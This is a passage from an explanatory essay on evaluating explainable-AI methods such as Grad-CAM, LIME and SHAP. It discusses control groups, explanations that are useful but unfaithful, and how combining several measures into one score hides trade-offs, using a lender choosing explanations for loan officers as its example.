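Kares and colleagues' study shows some signs of the second pattern. After the practice trials, 96 per cent of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate classifiers, and average satisfaction was close to 4 out of 5 in every group. But the groups were wrong 37 to 40 per cent of the time when predicting whether the classifier would be right about a photograph. If the classifier was right on more than 63 per cent of those photographs, someone who always answered "right" would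 have beaten the best group. Without a control group, the study can't show whether the maps were useless or the task was hard.

A control group's score usually shows whether the explanation didn't help or the test was too easy to reveal a benefit. If loan officers without explanations already score 5.5 out of 6, an explanation can't improve their score much, and the lender needs harder cases. If they score 3 and the explanation group scores 3.1, the lender should check whether the confidence interval for the difference rules out a worthwhile gain before calling the explanation useless.

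The third pattern, useful but unfaithful, is the easiest to ignore because users are doing well. Some errors don't affect a given task. For example, an explanation that swaps the shares for the repayment record and savings still lets an officer predict all 16 loan decisions. The lender could use it to help officers predict the model's decisions, but not to tell applicants that savings count for more than their repayment record.

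In other cases the benefit has nothing to do with the model. A heatmap can help people by drawing their attention to the object in a photograph. To test for this, an evaluator can replace the classifier's weights with random ones, generate new heatmaps and show them to another group alongside the classifier's original outputs. If that group does as well as the one with the real heatmaps, within bounds fixed in advance, what the classifier learned contributes little to the benefit. The evaluator may then call the heatmaps a useful visual aid, but not explanations of the classifier.

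### Why one combined score hides the conflict

Some researchers combine several measures into one score. *Unifying VXAI* lists weighted sums and harmonic means among the proposals and finds no consensus on how to combine them. Kares and colleagues' data show how combining measures can go wrong.

Suppose an evaluator ranks the three methods within each family, from 1 for the best to 3 for the worst, adds each method's ranks, and chooses the method with the lowest total. The computational ranking is based on average rank over the seven metrics, the objective ranking on the error in estimating accuracy, and the subjective ranking on satisfaction.

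| How the evaluator treats the data | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness as the paper reads it | **4** | 5 | 9 |
| Sparseness corrected | **5** | **5** | 8 |
| Sparseness corrected, satisfaction counted as a tie | 6 | **5** | 7 |

Whether Grad-CAM wins, ties or loses depends on whether higher or lower scores on one metric are treated as better, and on whether a satisfaction gap of 0.07 points counts as a difference. The totals alone don't show that each choice affects the result, or that the methods have different strengths.

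Weights don't solve this. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) rates explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combines them with fixed weights, but keeps three separate results for different stakeholders. One covers auditability and traceability, another covers comprehensibility and actionability, and the third covers fidelity, debugging and efficiency. Before adjustments for context, the formulas give these results (the average in the last column is an addition):

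| Method | Audit | Comprehension | Fidelity and debugging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Rule extraction | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Averaging the ratings makes the three methods look almost interchangeable, although each is best for a different purpose. The ratings come from a synthesis of the literature rather than new measurements, but averaging measured scores would have the same effect.

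Averages also let a high score in one family make up for a low score in another. An explanation that scores 0.9 on satisfaction, 0.9 on prediction and 0.3 on faithfulness averages 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 on all three. The harmonic mean penalises the low score more, but it gives 0.54 whichever family had the 0.3. An auditor who sees only that number can't tell whether the explanation was unfaithful or users were dissatisfied with it.

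Combined scores are easier to defend for narrower purposes. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, use ranks on several computational metrics to merge the outputs of different explanation methods, so they don't trade off users' performance against computational results. Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, calculate a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each method and article of the EU's AI Act. They weight each property by its importance in the law and warn that the scores are meaningful only relative to the methods compared, so a lender couldn't take a score of 0.8 as proof that its own explanations comply.

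A lender that must pick one explanation can use a rule fixed before the study. For example, it could reject any explanation that fails either of two faithfulness tests, choose from the rest the one that helps officers predict the model's output most accurately, and use ratings only to decide between explanations with equivalent prediction results. It should still publish the results of each measure separately, because a regulator or a refused applicant may need a different rule.
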